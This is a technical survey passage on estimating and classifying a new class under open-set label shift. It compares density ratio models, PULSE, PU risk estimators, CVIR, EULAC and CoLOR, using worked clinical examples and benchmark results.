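Liu and colleagues handle the unspecified baseline by placing a probability weight on each observed source and target case. They estimate the weights, coefficients and shares that make all the data most likely, using an EM algorithm that treats the classes of the target cases as hidden variables.

The E-step calculates the probability that each target case $x_i$ belongs to each class, using the current shares and coefficients:

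$$w_{ij} = \frac{\pi_j \exp\!\big(a_j+b_j^{\top}\phi(x_i)\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{k+1}\pi_l \exp\!\big(a_l+b_l^{\top}\phi(x_i)\big)}, \qquad a_1 = 0,\; b_1 = 0.$$

The M-step sets each share to the average of these probabilities over the target data, as in MLLS. It then updates the coefficients with a multinomial logistic regression, which predicts one of several classes. Each labelled source case enters the regression once, under its true class, and each target case enters $k+1$ times, once under each class, with weight $w_{ij}$. The new class has no labelled cases, so only weighted target cases determine its coefficients.

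The regression's constants also reflect how many cases of each class it uses, and the algorithm has to remove this effect. Suppose the source data contain 400 cases of the baseline class, and the target data contain 1,200 cases, of which 20% belong to the baseline class and 40% to the new class. The regression uses 400 + 240 = 640 baseline cases and 480 new-class cases, so the algorithm subtracts $\log(480/640) = -0.29$ from the constant for the new class.

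The two steps alternate until the likelihood hardly changes. The algorithm has to learn what the new class looks like as well as estimate the shares, and it can stop at a local peak. MLLS estimates only the shares, and its likelihood has no false peaks. Liu and colleagues recommend starting the algorithm from several values and comparing the likelihoods.

### Confidence intervals

The likelihood also provides a confidence interval for each share. To test a new share of 0.35, for example, the analyst fixes it at that value, fits everything else again and measures how far the log-likelihood falls from its maximum. Let $\ell(\hat\theta)$ be the maximum and $\ell(\hat\theta_j)$ the highest value with $\pi_j$ fixed. Liu and colleagues prove that, at the true share,

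$$2\big(\ell(\hat\theta)-\ell(\hat\theta_j)\big)$$

approaches a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom as the samples grow. The 95% interval contains every share for which this quantity is at most 3.84.

Liu and colleagues describe these as, to their knowledge, the first statistically valid intervals for open-set label shift. Sanderson and Scott had already calculated intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly reweighting the data to measure how much an estimate varies. They calculated an upper limit for each class, then set its lower limit to one minus the sum of the other classes' upper limits. These intervals contained the true share 94.7% of the time on the two-class datasets and 97.2% on the larger ones, but 81.8% on a thyroid dataset with only 33 test cases. Sanderson and Scott supported their intervals with experiments, while Liu and colleagues also prove that,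 in large samples, theirs contain the true share as often as intended.

The proof requires the new class's true share to be above zero. If there is no new class, the data contain no information about its coefficients, and the chi-squared limit may not hold. The interval is therefore suited to estimating the share of a new class when the analyst already believes it is present. Deciding whether a new class exists requires a different test.

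### Tests of the model

Liu and colleagues compared their method with PULSE in a simulation with three known classes and one new class. Each class had a normal distribution in six dimensions with a standard deviation of 1. The centre of the new class was 1.7 standard deviations from the centres of two known classes, so the classes overlapped heavily. The source and target samples each had 1,200 cases, and the target shares were 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

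The next table gives the results over 1,000 repetitions when the balance of known classes shifted. The typical error is the root mean square error, which combines bias and random variation. Liu and colleagues do not list results for the baseline class.

| Class | True share | PULSE, average | PULSE, typical error | Density ratio model, average | Density ratio model, typical error | Coverage of 95% interval |
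|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second known class | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.047 | 0.200 | 0.019 | 94.0% |
| Third known class | 0.200 | 0.192 | 0.055 | 0.198 | 0.033 | 93.8% |
| New class | 0.400 | 0.420 | 0.105 | 0.403 | 0.040 | 95.1% |

PULSE's largest bias was 0.025, or 12.5% of the true share. Results were similar without a shift, and coverage across both settings ranged from 93.3% to 95.1%. Most of PULSE's error for the new class was random. A bias of 0.020 and a typical error of 0.105 imply that the estimates varied between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.103. PULSE would therefore often miss the true share by 0.1 in a single sample of this size, even though its average estimate is nearly right.

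Overlap also makes the density ratio model less precise. If the analyst knew the class of all 1,200 target cases, the standard error of the new class's share would be 0.014. The model's typical error is almost three times as large.

This simulation favours the density ratio model because the data follow its formula exactly. A second test used real data on mobile phones, with 20 features such as memory size and weight. The phones fall into four price bands of 500 each. Liu and colleagues left the most expensive band out of the source data and included half of each of the other three. The target data contained the remaining 750 phones from those three bands and all 500 from the most expensive band.

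| Price band | True share | Density ratio model | 95% interval | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.200 | 0.207 | 0.185–0.230 | 0.112 |
| Second | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.166–0.210 | 0.133 |
| Third | 0.200 | 0.191 | 0.170–0.214 | 0.368 |
| Highest (new) | 0.400 | 0.414 | 0.387–0.442 | 0.388 |

All four intervals contain the true shares. PULSE was slightly more accurate on the new share, with an error of 0.012 compared with 0.014, but its estimates for the known bands were far off. It estimated almost twice the true share for the third band and too small a share for each of the two cheapest. Across 100 random splits of the target data, the density ratio model classified 94.5% of phones correctly, and PULSE classified 78.9% correctly.

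The order of the bands may explain the PULSE errors. A classifier trained on the three cheaper bands learns that more memory and better features make the third band more likely. The most expensive phones have even more memory and better features, so they can score highest for the third band. The top bin for that band would then be full of new cases, which would inflate its rough share. A clinic could face the same problem if a new disease resembled an extreme form of a known one.

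The phone data do not test the correction for label shift, because the three known bands are equally common in both samples. An analyst could have solved this as a single PU problem without resampling.

### Choosing between the methods

The two methods fail under different conditions. PULSE makes no assumption about the shape of the new class and can use any classifier, so it suits images and text. The new class can also combine several unrelated diseases, as long as none of them falls in the regions used for the known classes. PULSE is a reasonable choice when some cases of each known class are unmistakable and the samples are large. With dozens of known classes, its estimate of the new class's share is more reliable than its estimates of the known classes' shares.

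The density ratio model is more attractive when the classes overlap, the analyst has a modest number of informative measurements and the decision requires a confidence interval. Its main weakness is that it assumes a shape for the new class. Labelled data can show whether the formula describes the differences between known classes, but the new class has no labelled cases to check it against directly. If the formula is wrong, a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong share.

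The assumption is especially doubtful when the new class is a mixture. Suppose one new disease raises a blood measurement and another lowers it. Each may follow the formula separately, but the ratio of the merged class to the baseline is high at both extremes, a shape the exponential of a linear function can't have. Adding the squared measurement as a feature might help here, but the analyst would have to anticipate needing it.

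Both tests of the density ratio model used three known classes, at most 20 measurements and a new-class share of 0.4. Liu and colleagues leave data with many features and the effects of a wrong formula to future work. For images, they suggest using features from a pretrained network, which may number in the hundreds or thousands, but they report no test of this.

A third option is Ye and colleagues' method, which uses a reference set and needs no retraining when the shares change, while PULSE has to train its second classifier on each new target sample. A clinic that wants weekly estimates may prefer Ye and colleagues' method if the reference examples are about as easy to detect as the new disease. If nobody knows what the new disease looks like, PULSE has the advantage of learning from the target cases.

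## Classifying individual cases once the shares are known

A share estimate gives the number of new cases but does not identify them. In the worked example, a clinic may know that 200 of its 1,000 patients have the new disease N. If it labelled 200 patients N at random, the count would be correct, but only about 40 of those patients would have the disease.

A method's estimate of the new class's share can also disagree with how it classifies individual cases. Garg and colleagues reported in 2022 that *k*-PU estimated the new class's share at about zero on the CIFAR-100 photographs, yet its classifiers labelled 99.1% of the new images as new. The classifiers also rejected most known images and labelled only 22.6% of all known images correctly. On DermNet, PULSE estimated the new share to within 0.043 but recognised only 57.7% of the new cases.

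### The probability of each class

The probability that a case has disease A is the probability that it belongs to any known class, multiplied by the probability of A among known cases with the same input. Let $d(x)$ be the probability that a target case with input $x$ is new. Then

$$P(j\mid x) = \big(1-d(x)\big)\,\frac{(\pi_j/s_j)\,g_j(x)}{\sum_{l=1}^{k}(\pi_l/s_l)\,g_l(x)} \quad (j \le k), \qquad P(k+1\mid x) = d(x).$$

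The fraction is the E-step formula from MLLS, which adjusts the source classifier's probabilities to the target shares. It depends only on the relative shares of the known classes, because multiplying every $\pi_j$ by the same number does not change it. PULSE uses this formula to combine its two classifiers.

For the "unsure A" cell, the source classifier gives probabilities of 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B. The ratios of target to source share are 0.6 for A and 1.0 for B, so the adjusted probabilities are 0.545 and 0.455. Known cases make up $0.06+0.05=0.11$ of the 0.27 of target data in this cell, so a patient there has a known disease with probability 0.407. Multiplying the adjusted probabilities by 0.407 gives 0.22 for A and 0.19 for B, which leaves 0.59 for N. Adjusting with BBSE's incorrect shares gave A a probability of 0.64, because that correction assigns no probability to N.

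| Score cell | A | B | N | Most probable class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident A | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Unsure A | 0.222 | 0.185 | 0.593 | N |
| Unsure B | 0.176 | 0.588 | 0.235 | B |
| Confident B | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |

Assigning each patient to the most probable class is correct for 82% of patients, and no other rule based on these four cells does better. But this rule labels 270 patients as N when only 200 have it. Of those 270, 110 have a known disease, and the rule misses 40 patients with N in the "unsure B" cell. Counting the labels would therefore overestimate N's share, even though every probability is exact.

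### The unbiased risk

With images there are no cells to list, so the analyst has to train a classifier to estimate $d(x)$. This is difficult because no case is labeled "new".

The analyst can reuse a classifier that separates source from target cases, after first resampling the source data so that A and B have their target ratio of three to five. If the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives a case a probability $h$ of coming from the source, the case belongs to a known class with probability $\alpha h/(1-h)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of target cases in the known classes. In "unsure A", $h$ is 0.337 and the formula gives the correct 0.407. But a flexible network can memorise which training cases were unlabelled, which makes its probabilities wrong.

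Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama took a different route in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2014). They rewrote the error that a classifier would make on labelled target data so that an analyst can calculate it without labels. Let $L_K(x)$ be the loss, or penalty, for the classifier's output if the case is known, and $L_N(x)$ the loss if it is new. Let $\mathbb{E}_S$, $\mathbb{E}_T$ and $\mathbb{E}_N$ be averages over the resampled source data, the target data and the new class. The expected loss, called the risk, is

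$$R = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_S[L_K] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_N[L_N].$$

The analyst can't calculate the last average. But the target data are a mixture of known and new cases, so subtracting the known part leaves the new part:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_N[L_N] = \mathbb{E}_T[L_N] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_S[L_N].$$

Substituting this into the risk gives a formula that uses only source data, target data and the known share. For a fixed classifier, the resulting estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true risk on average over repeated samples.

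The next table applies the formula to three rules in the worked example, with a loss of 1 for each mistake between "known" and "new".

| Cells labelled new | Known cases labelled new | New cases missed, by subtraction | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Unsure A | 0.11 | 0.73 − 0.69 = 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Unsure A and unsure B | 0.24 | 0.56 − 0.56 = 0 | 0.24 |

The formula correctly selects the second rule without a single labelled case of N.

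### Why the risk becomes negative

The formula is reliable for a fixed classifier, but training selects the classifier that makes the estimated risk as small as possible. Suppose a large network memorises its training data and labels every source case known and every target case new. The first two averages are then zero and the subtracted term is 0.8, so the estimated risk is −0.8, although a rate of mistakes can't be negative. With a loss that has no upper limit, such as the logistic loss, the estimate has no lower limit.

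Kiryo, Niu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017). They trained a network to separate even from odd digits using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. The training risk kept falling and became negative, while the risk on test data stopped improving. At the end of training, the network did worse than one trained in the ordinary way on 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits.

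Their correction uses the fact that the loss on new cases can't be below zero:

$$R_{\text{nn}} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_S[L_K] + \max\big\{0,\; \mathbb{E}_T[L_N]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_S[L_N]\big\}.$$

The algorithm trains the network in small batches. When the subtraction gives a negative result for a batch, the algorithm adjusts the network to raise that result, which partly undoes the memorisation. This correction makes the risk estimate slightly too high on average, but Kiryo and colleagues proved that for a fixed classifier with some loss on new cases, the bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow.

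They compared the two risks on four datasets with 1,000 labelled positives each. The unbiased version overfitted the training data and the non-negative version did not. The non-negative version also beat ordinary training that used a few hundred labelled negatives on three of the datasets and matched it on the fourth. But minimising the clipped risk can still favour memorisation. In the example above, the network that memorised everything would have a corrected risk of zero, below the best rule's 0.15.

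### Discarding likely known cases

The retraining step used with best-bin estimation attacks memorisation more directly. Garg and colleagues named its objective the conditional value ignoring risk, or CVIR, in 2021. Before each pass, the algorithm sets aside the fraction $\alpha$ of target training cases with the highest $L_N$, the loss from treating them as new. The objective is

$$L_{\text{CVIR}} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_S[L_K] + \mathbb{E}_T[w\,L_N],$$

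where $w(x)$ is 1 for the cases it keeps and 0 for the others. If the network ranks every new case above every known one, the cases set aside are exactly the known cases, and the formula equals the true risk.

Garg and colleagues (2022) proved that the procedure can reach this point. They considered two groups with Gaussian distributions, each cut in half so that a flat gap separates the groups. They assumed a linear classifier, unlimited data, and an analyst who knows the true known share. If the classifier starts better than one that gives every case a probability of 0.5, CVIR converges to a classifier that separates the groups perfectly.

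Garg and colleagues first prove that the loss settles and its slope approaches zero, because each training step lowers the loss and choosing again which cases to set aside can't raise it. They then prove that the slope can't approach zero while the classifier still confuses the groups, because the slope always has a component that turns the classifier towards the correct boundary. They warn that on other separable data, training could stall with some known cases kept as new and scored at 0.5. They suggest an extra penalty for misclassifying labelled known cases, but leave the proof for later work.

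A small experiment, which the theorem doesn't cover, used 1,000 measurements per case but only 250 known and 250 unlabelled cases. As training continued, accuracy fell for the plain source-against-target classifier and for both of the earlier risks, but stayed stable for CVIR. Starting CVIR from a briefly trained source-against-target classifier improved it further, because CVIR then set aside more of the right cases.

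Garg and colleagues tried replacing two parts of PULSE with DEDPUL and an older training objective, the non-negative risk. Together, the replacements worsened the share estimates and lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 30.1% on CIFAR-100.

CVIR is more stable than the unbiased risk but can be less well calibrated when the classes overlap. In the worked example, it would keep 200 of the 1,000 patients as new, all from the 270 in "unsure A". The trained classifier would then give N a probability of 0.65 in that cell, where the correct value is 0.59. In "unsure B", it would give N a probability of zero, although 24% of patients there have N. The classifier would still pick the most probable class in each cell. With unlimited data, the unbiased risk with a logistic loss would give the correct probabilities in both cells.

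### Comparing PU classifiers under one protocol

Papers on PU learning often test their methods in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first benchmark to run many of these methods under the same conditions. No method performed best on every dataset or measure, and some early, simple methods classified well.

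Wang and colleagues found that many earlier papers chose settings or decided when to stop training with validation data that included labelled negatives, which a real user would not have. They recommend a proxy for accuracy that doesn't need those labels. The analyst doubles the share of known cases, $\alpha$, multiplies the result by the fraction of held-out known cases that the classifier calls known, and adds the fraction of target cases that it calls new. On average this equals the true accuracy plus $\alpha$. For the rule that labels "unsure A" new, the proxy is $2\times0.8\times0.8625+0.27=1.65$, which is the true accuracy of 0.85 plus 0.80. Since $\alpha$ is the same for every classifier, the proxy ranks them correctly if the held-out samples are large and the share is right.

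A second proxy treats every target case as new and measures how well the scores rank known cases above target cases. It ranks classifiers in the same order as AUROC does and doesn't require knowing the share. However, it doesn't show where to put the threshold.

The other fault is in how the experimenters create the unlabelled data. In many tests they start with one pool, label some of its positives and remove them. If half the pool is positive and they label half of those, the share of positives in the remaining pool falls from a half to a third. The unbiased and non-negative risks assume that the unlabelled data contain the same share of positives as the data the classifier will be used on, and removing the labelled positives breaks this assumption. Wang and colleagues found that methods of this kind then do much worse unless the experimenter corrects the formula. In open-set label shift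 the source and target samples are separate, so comparisons based on a single pool can underrate the methods that fit the problem best.

The benchmark does not cover how to estimate the share. Newer work also treats estimation as a separate step. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* presents a training method that can take its share from any PU estimator. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) develops another non-negative risk for data in which one class is much rarer and some unlabelled positives are hard to tell from negatives. Both conditions are likely early in an outbreak.

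### One risk for all classes

The known-against-new classifier and the source classifier can also be trained together. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues extended the unbiased risk to several known classes in *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes* (2019), before the 2022 paper named open-set label shift. They call the new class an "augmented class."

Their method, EULAC, trains one score $f_j$ for each of the $k+1$ classes and assigns each case to the class with the highest score. Let $\psi(z)$ be a loss that is small when $z$ is large and positive. The risk is

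$$R = \mathbb{E}_T\Big[\psi(f_{k+1})+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\psi(-f_j)\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[\psi(f_y)-\psi(-f_y)+\psi(-f_{k+1})-\psi(f_{k+1})\big],$$

where $y$ is the true class of a source case. The first average treats every target case as new. The second uses labelled cases to reverse this for the known share, by rewarding a high score for the true class and a low score for the new one. For some losses, including the logistic loss, the second bracket simplifies to $f_{k+1}-f_y$. With suitable models, training then has no false minimum in which to stop.

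The basic version assumes that the known classes keep their relative shares, but in the worked example those shares change. Subtracting 0.8 of the original source data from the target data would leave 7% of all target cases unexplained in "confident B", so the method would treat a fifth of the patients in that cell as new, although all of them have B. To allow for such changes, Zhang and colleagues added a version that gives each known class its own target share, estimated one class at a time with the kernel method of Ramaswamy and colleagues.

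They tested the basic version of EULAC on nine datasets, withholding half the classes and using 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases. It had the highest macro-F1 score on eight of the nine. Macro-F1 is an average over classes that penalises both missed cases and false labels. On vehicle sensor data, EULAC scored 77.3 and the next-best method scored 54.1. Four of the six competing methods did not use the unlabelled data. A neural network version reached an AUROC of 85.2 for new images on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.9 for the best earlier method. It had no real advantage on two sets of digits, where the best earlier method already scored above 90.

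In another test, Zhang and colleagues varied the proportions of five known digits while the other five digits made up half the target data. The basic version lost accuracy as the shift grew, and the version with separate shares was the most accurate under a large shift. *A Generalized Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes* (2023) extended the formula to any loss function and added a penalty for negative risks.

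### How an error in the share moves the boundary

All of these classifiers depend on an estimated share. If the analyst trains with the unbiased risk and uses $\hat\alpha$ instead of the true known share $\alpha$, the best classifier labels a case new when its true probability of being known is below

$$\frac{\alpha}{2\hat\alpha}.$$

The boundary is at a 0.5 probability of being new when the share is right. The next table gives the boundary for a true new share of 0.2.

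| Estimated new share | Labels a case new if its true probability of being new exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 (correct) | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0 |

Underestimating the new share makes the classifier slightly less likely than it should be to label a case new, while a large overestimate makes it label nearly every case new. In the four-cell example, the known-against-new labels stay the same for any estimate from about 0.02 to 0.47, because no cell has a probability close to the boundary. CVIR is more sensitive to the estimate in this example. If the estimate were 0.10, CVIR would keep only 100 patients as new, and its probability of N in "unsure A" would fall from 0.65 to 0.45.

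Experiments have found an asymmetry in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues varied the assumed known share on handwritten digits and found that overestimates did much less harm than underestimates. Kiryo and colleagues trained with shares of labelled-class cases from 80% to 120% of the true value and also found that low values hurt more. On three of their four datasets, an overestimate did at least as well as the true value. They attribute this to overfitting, since a higher share strengthens their correction. That explanation applies to finite samples, but the boundary would still shift with unlimited data.

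Errors in the relative shares of the known classes also affect accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested a method by Zheng and Raskutti that takes all the shares as given. In their simulation with three known classes, the method was markedly less accurate when they set two of the known shares to 0.1 instead of the true 0.2. The density ratio model, which estimates the shares itself, labelled 71.5% of cases correctly, about 7 percentage points more than PULSE. Both figures are modest because the classes overlap heavily.

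### When mistakes have different costs

Choosing the most probable class makes sense only if all mistakes are equally bad. A clinic may consider it worse to send a patient with a new infectious disease home than to isolate a patient with a familiar one. Liu and colleagues give the general rule. If $q(i,j)$ is the cost of giving label $j$ to a case of class $i$, the best label is the one that minimises

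$$\sum_{i\ne j} q(i,j)\,P(i\mid x).$$

Suppose that missing a case of N costs 5 and every other mistake costs 1. For a patient in "unsure B", the label B has an expected cost of $0.176 + 5\times0.235 = 1.35$, and the label N costs 0.76. The clinic should therefore label these patients N, as possible cases, although 59% of them have B. Among 1,000 patients, this change raises the number of known cases labelled N from 110 to 240, but it catches the 40 cases of N that the equal-cost rule misses and lowers the total cost from 340 to 240. The best label for this cell changes from B to N once a missed case of N costs more than 2.5 times as much as any other mistake.

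Treating false alarms as much worse than other mistakes has the opposite effect. If labelling a known case N is more than 1.9 times as bad as any other mistake, the best label for "unsure A" becomes A, although only 22% of patients in that group have A.

These decisions need accurate probabilities, not just the correct most probable class. CVIR gives N a probability of zero in "unsure B", so those patients would stay labelled B however serious a missed case was. An analyst who uses CVIR when some errors are worse than others should first check its probabilities on a labelled sample of target cases. The density ratio model gives the probabilities directly, and Liu and colleagues proved that the average error in these probabilities shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size if the model's formula is right. Their experiments all treated every error as equally serious.

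## When the known classes also change in appearance

PULSE and the other pure-region methods assume that each known class looks the same in the source and target data. If it doesn't, they can report a new class where there is none.

Suppose a clinic replaces its X-ray scanner. No new disease has appeared, and the target shares are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. Images of B look the same as before, but the new scanner blurs some signs of A. The probabilities that a case of A falls in each of the four cells change from 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The proportions of the target data in the four cells are then 0.20, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.42.

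An analyst who still expects 70% of A's cases in "confident A" will calculate shares of $0.20/0.7 = 0.286$ for A and $0.42/0.7 = 0.60$ for B. That leaves 0.114 for a new class, or 114 of 1,000 patients counted as having a new disease that does not exist. PULSE gives the same answer, because after resampling both pure regions have a target-to-source ratio of 0.886.

The error depends on how the pure regions change. If the fraction of class $j$ in its pure region goes from $c_j$ to $c_j'$, the estimated new share differs from the true one by

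$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\pi_j\left(1-\frac{c_j'}{c_j}\right).$$

A scanner that made A clearer would have the opposite effect and could hide an outbreak. If 80% of A's cases received confident predictions, true shares of 0.35 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.05 for N would produce estimates of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.

Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, use PU learning to find altered images. Their labelled sample contains ordinary photographs. Their unlabelled sample contains both ordinary photographs and altered images of the same kinds of object, such as corrupted photographs, drawings and AI-generated pictures. The method starts from the unlabelled images least like the labelled ones and gradually adds others that resemble them. It performed as well as detectors trained on labelled examples of both groups. An analyst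 who assumes that the second group is a new class can therefore be wrong even when a PU method separates the two groups correctly.

### Why pure regions are no longer enough

An outbreak often changes the known classes too. In *Birds of an Odd Feather*, Wald and Saria (2023) describe a Michigan hospital that turned off its sepsis prediction tool early in the COVID-19 pandemic because it raised too many false alarms. The hospital had a new group of patients, but its other patients had also changed. At first only people with urgent needs came, and those with planned operations returned later.

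In *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, Chaudhari, Wald and Saria prove that strong positivity, which requires a pure region for every known class, is no longer enough to determine the answer under background shift. Their proof uses two known classes and four possible inputs. In the table, the proof's small constant is 0.01.

| Input | Class 1, source | Class 2, source | Target data | New class, first explanation | New class, second explanation |
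|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_4$ | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the first explanation, all the known cases have moved to $x_3$ and the new class is at $x_4$. In the second, the two groups swap places. Both explanations satisfy strong positivity, since the new class never occurs at $x_1$ or $x_2$. A rule that labels 90% of target cases correctly under one explanation labels 90% incorrectly under the other. No algorithm can determine which explanation is true, so none can guarantee accuracy better than chance.

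Chaudhari, Wald and Saria replace strong positivity with two assumptions. The new class must be separable from the known classes, and known target cases must stay within the range of inputs that the source can produce. As Wald and Saria state the first condition, the new class must also share no inputs with the source. Separability from the known cases in the target data isn't enough, because it already holds in both explanations above.

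With unlimited data, one can then classify target cases outside the source range as new and all others as known. This works however the known classes change their shares, mix of subtypes or appearance within that range.

Applied to the four cells, this rule correctly finds no new class in the new scanner's data, because every cell contains source cases. But it also finds none in the original worked example, where N makes up 20% of the target data, because A and B also occur in both of N's cells. The rule protects against background shift but misses a new class that overlaps with the known ones. Applying it to the original images is better, because they may contain features that separate N even though the four cells do not.

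### Flagging target cases under a cap

A finite sample doesn't show every input that the source could produce. Wald and Saria's method, CoNoC, therefore looks for a rule $h$ that flags as many target cases as possible while flagging very few source cases:

$$\max_h\; T(h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad S(h)\le\beta.$$

Here $T(h)$ and $S(h)$ are the fractions of target and source cases that the rule flags as new, and $\beta$ is a small cap. To see why this works, let $K(h)$ be the fraction of known target cases that the rule flags. The fraction of target cases that it labels incorrectly as new or known is

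$$\pi_{k+1}-T(h)+2(1-\pi_{k+1})K(h).$$

Flagging more target cases reduces the error as long as the added cases belong to the new class. The analyst can't measure $K(h)$, but under the two assumptions, a rule that flags no possible source case also flags no target case from a known class.

A domain discriminator, by contrast, is a classifier trained to separate source from target cases. Suppose elderly patients with A make up 10% of the source data and 50% of the target data, and 5% of the target patients have a new disease. A simple model might pick out either group but not both.

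| Group flagged | Source cases flagged | Target cases flagged | Error in separating source from target | Error in finding new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly patients with A | 10% | 50% | 30% | 55% |
| Patients with the new disease | 0% | 5% | 47.5% | 0% |

With equal samples, the discriminator flags the elderly patients because this separates source from target better than flagging the new disease. A 1% cap rules this out, and the new disease becomes the best group to flag. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the discriminator would rank the new cases highest even without the cap, so the cap helps mainly when data or models are limited.

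The cap has to be slightly above zero in a finite sample. A rule with a 1% cap can therefore flag a rare form of B as new if that form grows from 0.5% of the source data to 10% of the target data. Wald and Saria assume that groups this rare in the source stay rare among the known target cases, and call this the "scarcity of unicorns". If such groups grow, Wald and Saria's error bound contains a term that more data cannot reduce.

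### Scaling the method to neural networks

Wald and Saria found that maximising the number of target cases flagged as new worked poorly. This objective trains the model to treat every target case as new, although most belong to known classes, and the model overfits. Their method, CoNoC, instead trains the model to flag as few source cases as possible while flagging at least a chosen fraction of the target data. Since the right fraction is unknown, CoNoC trains a separate model for each of several candidate fractions.

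This is expensive for large networks. CoLOR, the method of Chaudhari and her or his co-authors, trains all the candidates together and also classifies the known classes:

1. Divide the source and target data each into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Build one network with shared layers, an output for each known class and ten further outputs called novelty heads. Give each head a different minimum fraction of target cases to flag, from 2% to 45%.
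3. Train everything at once. The known-class outputs learn from the source labels, and each novelty head learns to flag as few source cases as possible while meeting its minimum.
4. On the held-out data, discard every head that flags 1% or more of the source cases. Of the remaining heads, use the one that flags the most target cases.

A network can't easily learn from a count of flagged cases, so training uses a smooth approximation. Each head also has a penalty weight that rises while it falls short of its minimum. In one formula, the paper gives this minimum as a maximum, which would defeat its purpose.

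Chaudhari and colleagues also studied models with more parameters than training cases, which can fit their training data perfectly. In their simplified problem, the one known class moves in one direction between source and target, and a small new class lies in another. A discriminator can separate most source cases from target cases by the known class's movement and memorise the few new cases by their random noise, without learning what the new cases have in common. They prove that, under certain conditions, the discriminator's AUROC for finding new cases is below 50, worse than guessing, while the capped rule's is above 90. With source and target samples of equal size, the theorem applies only when the new class's share is below about 0.2%.

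In a simulation, CoLOR's AUROC fell as the new class became harder to separate. It was 94 when the new class's direction was at right angles to the background shift, 88 at 45 degrees, 69 at 22.5 degrees and 29 at about 11 degrees.

### Experiments with small new classes

Wald and Saria tested CoNoC on intensive care records (MIMIC-III) and mouse cell data (Tabula Muris). They withheld one diagnosis or cell type at a time and randomly changed the mix of the others. The new class made up between 0.5% and 6% of the target data. They measured each method's average precision, which reflects how well it ranks new cases above known ones, and divided it by the best method's score in that run. CoNoC averaged 99.5% of the best score on the intensive care records and 99.9% on the cells, while a domain discriminator averaged 79.7% and 81.5%. CoNoC had no advantage when the known classes did not shift.

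The CoLOR experiments used larger networks and three datasets:

- **SUN397** contains photographs of places. The known classes were types of indoor scene, and the mix of subtypes within each one, such as bakeries and banquet halls, differed between source and target. The new class was a group of natural outdoor scenes.
- **CIFAR-100** supplied four known groups: aquatic mammals, flowers, fish and birds. The mix of species changed within each group, and the new class was one of five other categories, such as butterflies or rockets.
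- **Amazon Reviews** contains product reviews. The balance of positive and negative reviews changed within the known product categories, and the new class was another category.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for finding new cases. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores roughly the percentage of cases that are new.

| Dataset | New cases in target data | PULSE | Unbiased PU risk | Domain discriminator | CoLOR |
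|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 7% | 15 | 21 | 54 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7% | 17 | 18 | 24 | 33 |
| Amazon Reviews | 16% | 21 | 51 | 43 | 54 |

CoLOR led by a wide margin on SUN397 but by only three points on Amazon Reviews. On SUN397, background shift lowered the discriminator's score from 100 to 54 and CoLOR's from 99 to 91. PULSE scored only 20 even without the shift, so background shift explains little of its poor result.

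Better features narrowed the gap between the discriminator and CoLOR. With features from CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, the discriminator scored 87 on SUN397 under background shift and CoLOR scored 95. On CIFAR-100, a method that uses CLIP without learning from the source data scored 74, and CoLOR scored 33. But CoLOR used a small network trained from scratch in that comparison, and CLIP may already have seen pictures of the "new" categories during pretraining.

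CoLOR's advantage on SUN397 was greatest when new cases made up less than 20% of the target data. Above 30%, the other methods quickly caught up. Chaudhari and colleagues report that all the competing methods failed when the new share was below 1%. CoLOR's candidate fractions have to include small values. When the smallest was 20% instead of 2%, its AUPRC for scenes of water, ice and snow fell from 93 to 59.

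These results measure how well the methods rank cases. CoLOR is less reliable for estimating how many cases belong to the new class. In five runs where water, ice and snow scenes made up about 6% of the target data, the selected heads flagged between 8% and 18% of the data as new. The extra cases came from known classes, although the same heads had flagged fewer than 1% of held-out source cases.

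The tests also favour CoLOR's assumptions. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a classifier with the true labels to check that each new class was separable. Amazon Reviews did not fully pass this check, and CoLOR's lead there was narrow. In all three datasets, the background shift changed the mix of familiar subtypes or sentiments, and no test involved a new instrument. If a new scanner left a visible mark on every image, all known target cases would fall outside the source range, and CoLOR could flag every patient as new.

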